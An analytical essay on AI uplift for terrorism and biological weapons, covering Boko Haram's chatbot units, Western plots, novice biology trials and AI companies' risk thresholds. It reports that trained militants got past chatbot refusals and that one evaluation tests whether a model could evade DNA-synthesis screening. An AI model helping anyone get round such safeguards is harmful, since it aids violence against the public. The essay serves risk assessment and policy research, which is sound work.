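Help with diagnosing faults may be more useful than it sounds. Suppose a loaf comes out flat for one of five equally likely reasons, and the baker can test one reason a day. With only a recipe, the baker takes three days on average to find the cause. If a chatbot correctly narrows the list to two, the average falls to a day and a half. If it wrongly rules out the real cause, the baker wastes two days and takes four in total on average. Picking two reasons at random would include the real cause 40 per cent of the time and save no time on average, so a chatbot helps if it is right more often than that, though the baker still has to learn manual skills such as kneading.

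In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025), a lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation for the government, considered seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI. As Computer Weekly quotes him, a chatbot could make complex instructions easier to follow and give advice that would otherwise come from "a specialist human contact". But he thought the gains might be "incremental rather than dramatic" and were probably more relevant to lone attackers than to organised groups.

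### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence so far is about an organised group, the jihadist movement Boko Haram, which has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. It has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State's international network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of how both factions use AI. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

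*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, as ADF Magazine reports, although one interviewee could describe AI use in 2025. Almost everything they described therefore involved chatbots that are now about two years old or older.

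Former members named six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and said the factions consulted them before, during and after attacks. Fighters sometimes used AI in place of a missing manual, to identify captured weapons and learn how to operate and maintain them. They already had the weapons, so instructions may well have been what they lacked. This is close to Breaking Defense's hypothetical case of militants who capture a machine gun and can't read its manual.

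Other uses were more like having a teacher nearby. Al Jazeera's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026) reports that bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them as they worked and went back to the chatbot when they hit a problem. Juelich told AFP that militants had long been able to learn from the internet and experienced commanders. She says in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that the step-by-step answers and the chance to ask specific questions are new.

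AI also helped the factions review failures. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60. He told Juelich that AI helped the group learn that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. The use of small, well-coordinated units is widely known, and Boko Haram had been fighting for well over a decade, so the chatbot may have helped mainly with what RAND's study calls interpreting knowledge, by getting commanders to think about a defeat, which it could do only after the defeat had happened.

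Both factions set up special units to use the chatbots. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people, while Al Jazeera cites a former JAS commander who described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room. The members were bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers whom the leaders trusted, according to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to a commander or to the unit, which asked the chatbot and sent back an answer.

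The people typing the questions were mostly specialists, which matters for estimates of uplift because a chatbot could help experts and beginners in different ways. Beginners have more to gain, but they may not be able to ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer or carry out a good one, as experts can. If the factions put specialists in charge because beginners got poor results, then chatbots work best alongside practice and do not replace it.

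Security concerns could also explain the staffing, though. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that leaders restricted AI to trusted operators and certain ranks to keep oversight. They may have picked these people for their loyalty, or limited access because a laptop connected to the internet could give away a camp. Nobody has compared the units' results with those of untrained fighters using the same laptops.

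HSToday suggests that the units make the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. This is plausible when a faction loses a bomb-maker, because the accounts and the habit of using them remain. But the units need electricity, a connection, paid subscriptions and help from contacts outside Nigeria. A manual on a memory card needs much less, and no company can cut off access to it.

### Who taught the factions to use AI

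ISWAP's commanders learned to use chatbots from foreign operatives, whereas most people learn alone. Former members said the operatives, whom Juelich links to the Islamic State, led repeated in-person sessions between 2023 and 2025. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes one session where dozens of members sat around a big screen. A former commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. HSToday reports that 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. JAS got its training through different jihadist contacts.

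Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is spreading by the same routes that weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics have long taken. This fits Knoll's finding from Iraq that complex bombs stayed within social networks, although a chatbot, unlike a complex bomb, is about as easy to start using as a tool can be. The Islamic State did not just send a document, which suggests that written advice was not enough.

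Several things could explain why the Islamic State sent trainers. They brought laptops, set up accounts and paid for subscriptions, so they provided supplies as well as instruction. They also kept helping afterwards, which made the factions partly dependent on them and may have given the Islamic State some influence. The companies' safeguards may also have made training more valuable. Former members said the chatbots sometimes refused sensitive requests, and that those who got past the refusals had extensive training. If that is right, the safeguards did not stop these groups, but they did mean that using the chatbots took some skill and outside support.

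The interviews can't separate these explanations, because the teaching, the equipment and the accounts arrived together. They also cover only factions that had trainers, so they allow no comparison with a group that taught itself or one that received the laptops without the lessons. ASIS International quotes the study's inference that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State. That inference is reasonable given how the network operates, but an affiliate without territory might have trouble gathering 30 commanders for a lesson.

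### Jumping the trench

In one case, Boko Haram fighters drew on both a film and a chatbot. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* reports that a defensive trench stopped the fighters when they attacked a military base on motorcycles, and that they regrouped and asked AI for help before trying again. A former ISWAP member told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump in a film and used AI to learn how to do it.

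The group still had to put the chatbot's answer into practice. Political Wire's *Terrorist Groups Are Using AI to Gain an Edge in Battle* (2026) recounts that mechanics used the chatbot's tips to modify the motorcycles, and riders then dug their own holes and practised. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The former member said they got across in the next attack.

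If those 26 men were everyone who tried, 69 per cent of them died learning something that the chatbot had already explained. The instructions did not give them the skill, and the group also needed motorcycles, mechanics, a place to practise without interruption, and leaders willing to continue after the first deaths. A group short of any one of these could have received the same answer and still failed to get past the trench.

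But the jump was probably less difficult than the death toll suggests. The riders had filled the holes with broken glass and fire, so a fall that might otherwise have broken a leg could kill. A stunt instructor would have started with something safer and presumably stopped after the first bad crash. Perhaps the chatbot recommended that too and the commanders ignored it, but nobody has published the conversation.

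It is also unclear what would have happened without AI. The idea came from a film, and a search engine or a keen motorcyclist might have supplied the rest, in which case the chatbot saved some time. Alternatively, without the chatbot the group might have given up, or lost 40 men instead of 18. The story is equally consistent with all of these possibilities, which imply very different amounts of uplift.

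Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." This makes more sense for tasks where the main danger is a wrong choice than for the motorcycles, where trial and error killed 18 people even with AI. If a bomb-maker has to choose between two methods and one is likely to kill him, a correct answer saves him a potentially fatal test. A rider who knows exactly how fast to go still has to learn to do it through practice.

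Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, makes a similar claim to the fighter's in the university's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), arguing that AI allows "trial and error without necessarily having to try". This seems right for comparing plans on paper, but the trench example shows its limit. Kenney's distinction between techne and mētis still describes that limit fairly well, although a chatbot can probably take a learner further before they need to practise.

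### What the former members could and couldn't know

As HSToday makes clear, Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. ASIS International nevertheless interprets the accounts as showing uplift. The accounts describe gains, such as more powerful bombs, but nobody can compare these with what the group would have achieved without AI.

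The Islamic State's involvement makes the comparison especially difficult. Its network brought ISWAP the AI training, and Juelich says weapons skills had long arrived by the same kind of route. If ISWAP's bombs improved after 2023, the cause could have been the chatbots or a visitor who knew about bombs. A former member might sincerely credit the chatbot for something he mostly learned from the visitor who brought it.

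People who have left an armed group are also difficult witnesses, since some may exaggerate to seem important and others may blame a machine for their own choices. Juelich told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust. Her long involvement gave her some protection against unreliable accounts, as did her 57 interviews with 27 people. She spoke to each person about twice on average, so she had chances to check whether a story had changed.

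The 27 interviewees can't include any bomb-maker killed by a chatbot's wrong answer, and repeated interviews can't correct for that. His colleagues might have mentioned the death, but they may not have known what he asked. A former ISWAP commander told Juelich that the group had received answers on everything. This is weak evidence that the answers were good, because chatbots nearly always produce an answer. The specialists in the AI units were better placed to judge, and their continued use of the tools suggests that the answers were often useful.

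The AI companies have disputed the findings in different ways, but only Google has addressed whether the help was any good. A spokesman told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an obvious interest in the answer, and its review can't cover what the factions got from other companies' models. Its experts were also judging the text, and a bomb-maker with years of experience might need only a hint.

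In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic respond mainly by describing their safeguards. Both say their systems are built to refuse requests for help with violence, and OpenAI adds that it can disable accounts and work with the police. These statements are consistent with former members' accounts of occasional refusals that trained users could work around. Companies also say their safeguards have become stronger since 2024, but the models have become more capable too, so the study may overstate or understate how much help today's chatbots give.

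Some requests are hard to refuse because many people make them for innocent reasons. Juelich accepts that questions about motorcycle jumps, for example, are not necessarily nefarious, but she objects to the help with explosives. If much of the benefit came from ordinary questions about repairs and logistics, refusing every question about weapons would still have left much of that benefit.

Better evidence may already exist, since the companies may still have records of what the factions asked and what the models answered, and intelligence agencies may know which attacks followed. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where officials and company representatives could combine such information. She told the Washington Examiner that research like Juelich's is "not perfect" alone but could be very valuable alongside other sources. Matching even one bomb-maker's questions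 to his later work would show more about uplift than more interviews would.

### Reasons to expect a small effect

Some researchers doubt that AI changes terrorism very much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on the history of terrorists and technology to conclude that AI may empower individual terrorists, but that the reality will probably be more restrained than pessimists fear. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, criticises a "technological determinism" that portrays extremists of every kind as quick and skilful adopters of new technology.

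Horowitz's study gives them some support, since most of the groups in it never adopted suicide attacks. Boko Haram is also unusual. Juelich's study describes it as among the most adaptable armed groups, with a high capacity for innovation. Many groups have no territory, no foreign trainers and no engineers to spare for a special unit. These seem like fairly good reasons to think that they would use AI differently, although Klein sees no reason to think so.

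*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* says that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient, accessible and larger in scale, but finds limited evidence that they significantly enhance operational capability. The evidence may be limited because the effect is small or because few people have looked. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that there had been very little evidence of what was happening on the ground because research had concentrated on what models could do in theory. Her interviews are strong evidence against the claim that armed groups use AI only for propaganda, but much weaker evidence against the view that its effect on attacks is modest, since the former members described only conventional methods that the factions improved.

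### Plots in Europe and North America

Lone attackers and small cells are a better test of Hall's prediction, because they usually have no engineer to ask. ICCT counts at least eleven plots since early 2025 in which European or North American extremists used generative AI. In an October 2026 analysis, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova compared experts' predictions with twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported.

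Clara Broekaert, one of the two sceptics above, has documented a similar rise with Webber. According to Small Wars Journal, they found that plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. They also found that plotters used the tools to speed up learning and research, visualise scenarios and get interactive, step-by-step guidance. A manual can't provide interactive guidance. Broekaert can report the increase and still doubt that it has transformed terrorism.

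Known AI use among attack plotters would have risen somewhat even if chatbots were useless to them, because more people now use AI for everyday tasks like shopping and homework. Police also find out about AI use partly because chatbots leave records, whereas a plotter who read a printed manual and threw it away may leave none. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out that it is often hard to know how a plotter used AI, since security agencies don't release the information.

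A count of attacks that went ahead would help only if there were a comparison group. Unlike Hegghammer's data on returned fighters, a set of cases chosen because the plotters used AI has none. Twelve cases are also too few to give a precise rate. If three of twelve AI-assisted plots had ended in an attack, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. Even if AI had doubled or halved the plotters' chances, a sample that small would probably not reveal it.

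ICCT also cites Juelich's study as showing how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". That goes further than Juelich, who says users got around some safeguards. Those users also had trainers, several accounts and specialist colleagues, none of which a teenager working alone has. The tests of chatbots by the US Government Accountability Office and the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism don't settle how much such a person would gain, because they assess the models' answers and not whether anyone could act on them.

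Chat records from criminal cases might show whether a plotter asked a chatbot why something had failed, changed what he was doing, and then succeeded. If plotters repeatedly got past faults this way, the chatbot was giving some of the help a teacher would, but if most asked only for facts that a search would have found, it was serving as a manual. The records still couldn't show for certain what the same person would have managed alone, so researchers have turned to controlled trials that randomly assign who gets a chatbot.

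## What trials with novices have measured

Unlike the records of armed groups, a controlled trial can estimate what people would have managed without AI, and it counts everyone who fails. But no ethics board would let volunteers learn to build bombs or armed drones. Biology is easier to study because harmless and dangerous work need many of the same basic skills, so novices can practise on material that can't make anyone ill. A trial on assembling hobby drones would be about as safe, but AI companies and governments have singled out biology as one of the most important risks to study. The biology trials are therefore indirect evidence about roadside bombs and drones. They can show how far a chatbot's advice replaces practice, but not how hard it is to buy parts or hide a workshop, because the organisers provide the materials and the room.

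### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is the largest hands-on trial. The research group Active Site ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, randomly assigning 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks were a proxy for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

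Participants could retry a task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them or gave them a procedure. The organisers blocked email and messaging so they couldn't ask a friend. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from. The AI group could use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models ran without the extra filters that screen for dangerous requests, so refusals probably don't explain the results.

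The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

In the first row, four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the other group, so two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

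The organisers had planned for far more people to finish. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of novices would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. They clearly overestimated novices in general, but the trial doesn't rule out the ratio they expected, a little over two to one. With so few finishers, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable for mid-2025, because hardly anyone finished in either group, but the result doesn't show that AI made no difference.

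Results on the individual tasks suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, all but assembling DNA. Its advantage in growing cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference becomes significant if only people who attended regularly are counted, but dropping 25 people after random assignment makes the comparison less trustworthy, even though each group lost about the same number.

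After low completion rates made the separate comparisons hard to interpret, the researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so a longer trial might have found a clearer difference.

The success of the internet-only group is just as important for the dispute about practice. Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. More than half of these novices learned it in eight weeks with neither a mentor nor a chatbot. They did have plenty of practice and videos, which can show some of what a text leaves out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But neither group had a teacher in the room, so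 the trial can't show how much faster people would have learned from one.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One interpretation of the trial is that AI supplied good instructions but the novices lacked the manual skill to follow them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task.

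The laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than it appears from the original records, in which 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials but only 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. According to the notebooks, many people had asked for several sets of materials, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 people used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate of the hands-on work could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent.

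Choosing the materials took no manual skill and could be done on a computer, but the models often gave the novices wrong advice. So some of the knowledge the novices lacked seemed tacit but could have been written down. They had the same problem as a reader who has hundreds of manuals and can't tell which to trust.

Still, 17 of the 29 failed with the right materials and method, so the physical work was a serious obstacle too. The 41 per cent success rate may also overstate what novices can do. People who chose correctly were perhaps more careful, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. Their analysis came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that already had a position. A week earlier, SecureBio had published Jia, Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), which warns against relying on people's lack of laboratory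 experience for security. But the new counts come from what participants wrote down at the time.

Other evidence points to the quality of the advice, or to how people used it. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Using AI more did not predict success at growing cells. Forty per cent of AI users never uploaded a picture, although sending a photograph is the closest a chatbot user can get to having someone watch them work.

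### Answers on a screen

Novices gained much more from AI in a study of computer-based work that came out in the same month as the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

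Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. Models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which means the novices weren't using the tools as well as they could have.

A ratio of four can describe very different levels of ability, such as a rise from 5 to 21 per cent correct or from 20 to 83. Large ratios are also easier to get when people without help score close to zero. Several task sets asked people to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at random would get a list of four right one time in 16, and a list of ten one time in 1,024.

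Ten novices, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. This let each person serve as their own comparison, but ten people can't represent novices in general. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

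Even so, the effect is too large to dismiss, and the two studies used much the same generation of models, so better AI can't explain why the computer study found so much more uplift. The obvious explanation is that chatbots can only answer questions, and someone still has to do the physical work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

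Difficult manual work doesn't fully explain why more people didn't finish, however. Suppose a novice chooses a workable recipe one time in five and bakes it properly one time in four, so one attempt in 20 succeeds. If a chatbot raises the first chance to four in five but doesn't improve the baking, one attempt in five succeeds. Poor baking still keeps the success rate low, but the rate is four times as high as before. If AI had improved every decision in the laboratory as much as it improved answers on the computer, more people should have finished, even with poor manual skills.

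Part of the reason they didn't is that AI gave bad advice on one of the hardest decisions. Time probably mattered as well. A novice in a laboratory can see that the cells have died and look for another answer, which someone taking a test can't do. Over eight weeks, people with only the internet could find many of the right answers that a chatbot would have given them on the first day. The AI group's six-day lead in growing cells fits this explanation. A plotter with years to prepare, as Breivik had, might therefore gain less from AI than one in a hurry.

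### Putting a teacher's skill into words

Both biology studies tested what models already knew, while the experiment with novice tutors tested whether a model could work out what experts know from what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, researchers gave GPT-4o real conversations between maths tutors and primary school pupils. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The model then wrote guidance on responding to mistakes.

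The researchers recruited online participants who had never tutored maths and divided them into five groups of 85 to 99 people. One group got no guidance, and another got steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. The other three got guidance from GPT-4o, which was given the conversations for two of these groups but not for the third. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies and then responded to five pupils' mistakes. Guidance based on the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the steps from the interviews did.

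This is fairly good evidence that some unspoken skill can be written down, and that a model can do so when the expert can't. But the researchers scored the tutors' replies and did not measure whether pupils learned more. They used GPT-4o to rate how useful, caring and human the replies sounded, and it might favour guidance that it had written. As a check, experienced tutors rated 40 conversations, and they agreed with each other reasonably well on overall quality.

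Tutoring by text is also very different from physical work. Everything the expert tutors did was in the words they typed, so the model could examine all of it. A transcript from a laboratory or workshop would leave out how hard someone pressed, what they noticed and when they decided to start again, though video would capture some of this. The tutors could also apply a new rule in their next sentence, without training their hands first. The experiment is therefore better evidence about planning, diagnosing faults and teaching than about building anything.

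### Trials with other models

Two government organisations have also tested novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a small protein. All of them had the internet, and some also had OpenAI's o1, a model older than those in the Active Site trial. Ten people are too few to show a difference reliably, so the pilot was mainly useful for learning how to run a larger trial.

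Britain's AI Security Institute tested writing as well as laboratory work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 10 per cent of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 per cent succeeded with it, not 47. The result is close to that of Zhang and colleagues, which makes it more likely that the gain on written work is real.

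AISI also says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, so readers can't tell how many would have succeeded with only the internet. Heavier use may not have caused the success, because people who are making progress have more to ask about. Active Site found no such link for growing cells. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025 but doesn't name the ones the novices used.

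In a newer trial, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote virology plans with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the results, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model evidently helped, but the average plan still contained several serious errors, and nobody had to carry one out.

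Anthropic now has less reason to test beginners. MCNAIR explains in a September 2026 review of the company's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Its tests therefore focus on whether models can replace or speed up experts. This assumption is a cautious basis for choosing safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the models help.

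Other recent tests have no human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) tests how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out laboratory work in a simulation. These tests are quick to repeat with each new model, but novices in the computer study often did worse than the models they were using, so a model's score is a poor guide to what a novice will achieve with it.

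No laboratory or government institute seems to have published a hands-on trial of novices using the models of 2026. METR says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. In its post, METR proposes a new trial about every six months and argues that a shortage of people who can run one is a bigger obstacle than money.

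A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025 and answer badly written questions better. In the DNA task, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials. If all 60 had used the right materials and method, and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate covers only one task, and it is optimistic because people who chose the wrong materials or method may also have been worse at the laboratory work.

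Even a large effect in such a trial would not imply a proportional increase in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

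## How to put practice and supplies into an uplift estimate

Anyone estimating risk from a trial result has to decide how the four inputs combine, how often people try, and what they lose when they fail. AI companies have to take some view on these questions whenever they release a model, but they mostly express it in words rather than numbers.

### How companies and governments set thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical document released with the model, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution,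 but not CB-2.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry as one of three areas of severe risk. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that a High-capability model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical-capability model could open new ones. The company treats two of its 2026 models as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

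The High threshold measures uplift against an unusual baseline, the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the requirement that a model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with those tools. Suppose a novice would succeed 5 per cent of the time with the 2021 tools, 10 per cent with chatbots that are already free, and 12 per cent with a new model. The uplift is 2.4 times against the 2021 tools but only 1.2 times against the free chatbots. The 2021 comparison is better for judging how AI as a whole has changed the risk, and the comparison with free chatbots is better for judging what the company would achieve by withholding the new model.

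Thresholds are also hard to compare between companies. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note that Google DeepMind's threshold for computer attacks depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. They propose converting both into expected harm, which is the number of attempts a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. Their benchmark is laws in California and New York that require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They give illustrative figures for computer attacks but find too little evidence to do the same for biological weapons.

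*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also keeps attempts, success and severity separate, but rates them in words, using the probability scale of British intelligence assessments. It rates AI-assisted planning as likely to raise both the number of attempts and the success rate. It rates the spread of AI capabilities to new groups as "highly likely" to raise the success rate but unlikely to raise the number of attempts. A laboratory trial can inform only the estimate of success.

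In practice, companies don't always wait for a model to cross a threshold. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds. In 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and added protections anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that a series of warning levels would make such decisions easier for outsiders to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the latest model falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher score would have changed the company's mind.

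### What the tests measure

CB-1 includes using the weapon, so in principle it depends on all four inputs. But many of the tests behind it involve only reading and writing, so they test only instructions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which experts average 0.22. It also passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two long tasks in which a model designs a laboratory process without carrying it out.

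Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, which would have required a score of 70 per cent. The margin of error on the 63 per cent was 13 points either way, so the trial could hardly show whether the model had reached the threshold.

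All the participants' plans also had critical failures. If one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, none of the plans would have worked, and the 2.53 is a ratio of scores rather than of chances of success.

Anthropic also asks specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop attack scenarios with a model and rate its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's opinion can change the result a lot, which supports MCNAIR's recommendation that Anthropic test its models with more people and bring in independent assessors.

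These specialists can consider supplies and organisation, but they judge a plan from experience, without anyone having to place an order or wait for a delivery. One automated test does cover part of the supply problem, which is whether a model could get around the checks made by companies that sell DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the scores reflect what would work in practice and intends to drop the test.

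| Method | Instructions | Practice | Supplies | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets and design tasks | Measured | No | Rarely | No |
| Planning trials | Measured | No | On paper | On paper |
| Expert ratings of attack plans | Judged | Judged | Judged | Judged |
| Hands-on laboratory trials | Measured together with practice | Measured together with instructions | Provided by the organisers | No |

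### Multiplying the inputs

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 chance of having sound instructions, a 0.2 chance of having enough practice and a 0.3 chance of getting the supplies. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. A chatbot that raises the chance of sound instructions to 0.9 raises the result to 5.4 per cent, an uplift of 1.8 times. If it also finds faults well enough to raise the chance of enough practice to 0.3, the result is 8.1 per cent, an uplift of 2.7 times.

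Improving one input can multiply an attacker's chances of success by at most one divided by the chance that the input was already good enough. This attacker's instructions were already sound half the time, so perfect instructions could only double the chances of success. Practice was good enough only one time in five, so perfect practice would multiply them by five.

The same calculation shows that practice is the bottleneck, as long as each extra 0.1 is about equally hard to achieve. Adding 0.1 to instructions raises the chance of success from 3 to 3.6 per cent. Adding it to supplies gives 4 per cent, and adding it to practice gives 4.5 per cent.

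In a trial whose organisers provide the supplies, these attackers would succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI and 18 per cent with it. The ratio is still 1.8, so it also applies to people who have to find their own supplies, but for them the gain shrinks from eight percentage points to 2.4.

When either of two routes is enough, as with the baker's raising agents, Anterola and colleagues use a different formula instead of multiplying the chances. If an attacker has a 0.3 chance with each of two unconnected suppliers, the chance that at least one delivers is 0.51. A chatbot that only found the second supplier would raise the attacker's chance of success from 3 to 5.1 per cent, nearly as much as the better instructions did.

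Multiplication also treats each step as either a success or a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that its models therefore miss cases in which a partly successful step makes a later one harder. This matters when estimating the effect of practice, because a beginner's work may be good enough to continue with but still have flaws that cause trouble later.

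### When only the weakest input counts

The inputs may be correlated. Suppose there are 100 groups, of which 50 have sound instructions, 30 have supplies and 20 have enough practice. If the inputs were distributed independently, about three groups would have all of them. But a sponsor that sends trainers often sends parts and money too, as Iran did in Iraq. In the extreme case, all 20 practised groups are among the 30 with supplies, and all 30 are among the 50 with instructions. Then 20 groups succeed, which is the number that have the scarcest input, practice. Giving good instructions to another 40 groups would not raise that number, because none of them has enough practice to use them.

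| | Unrelated inputs | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 20% |
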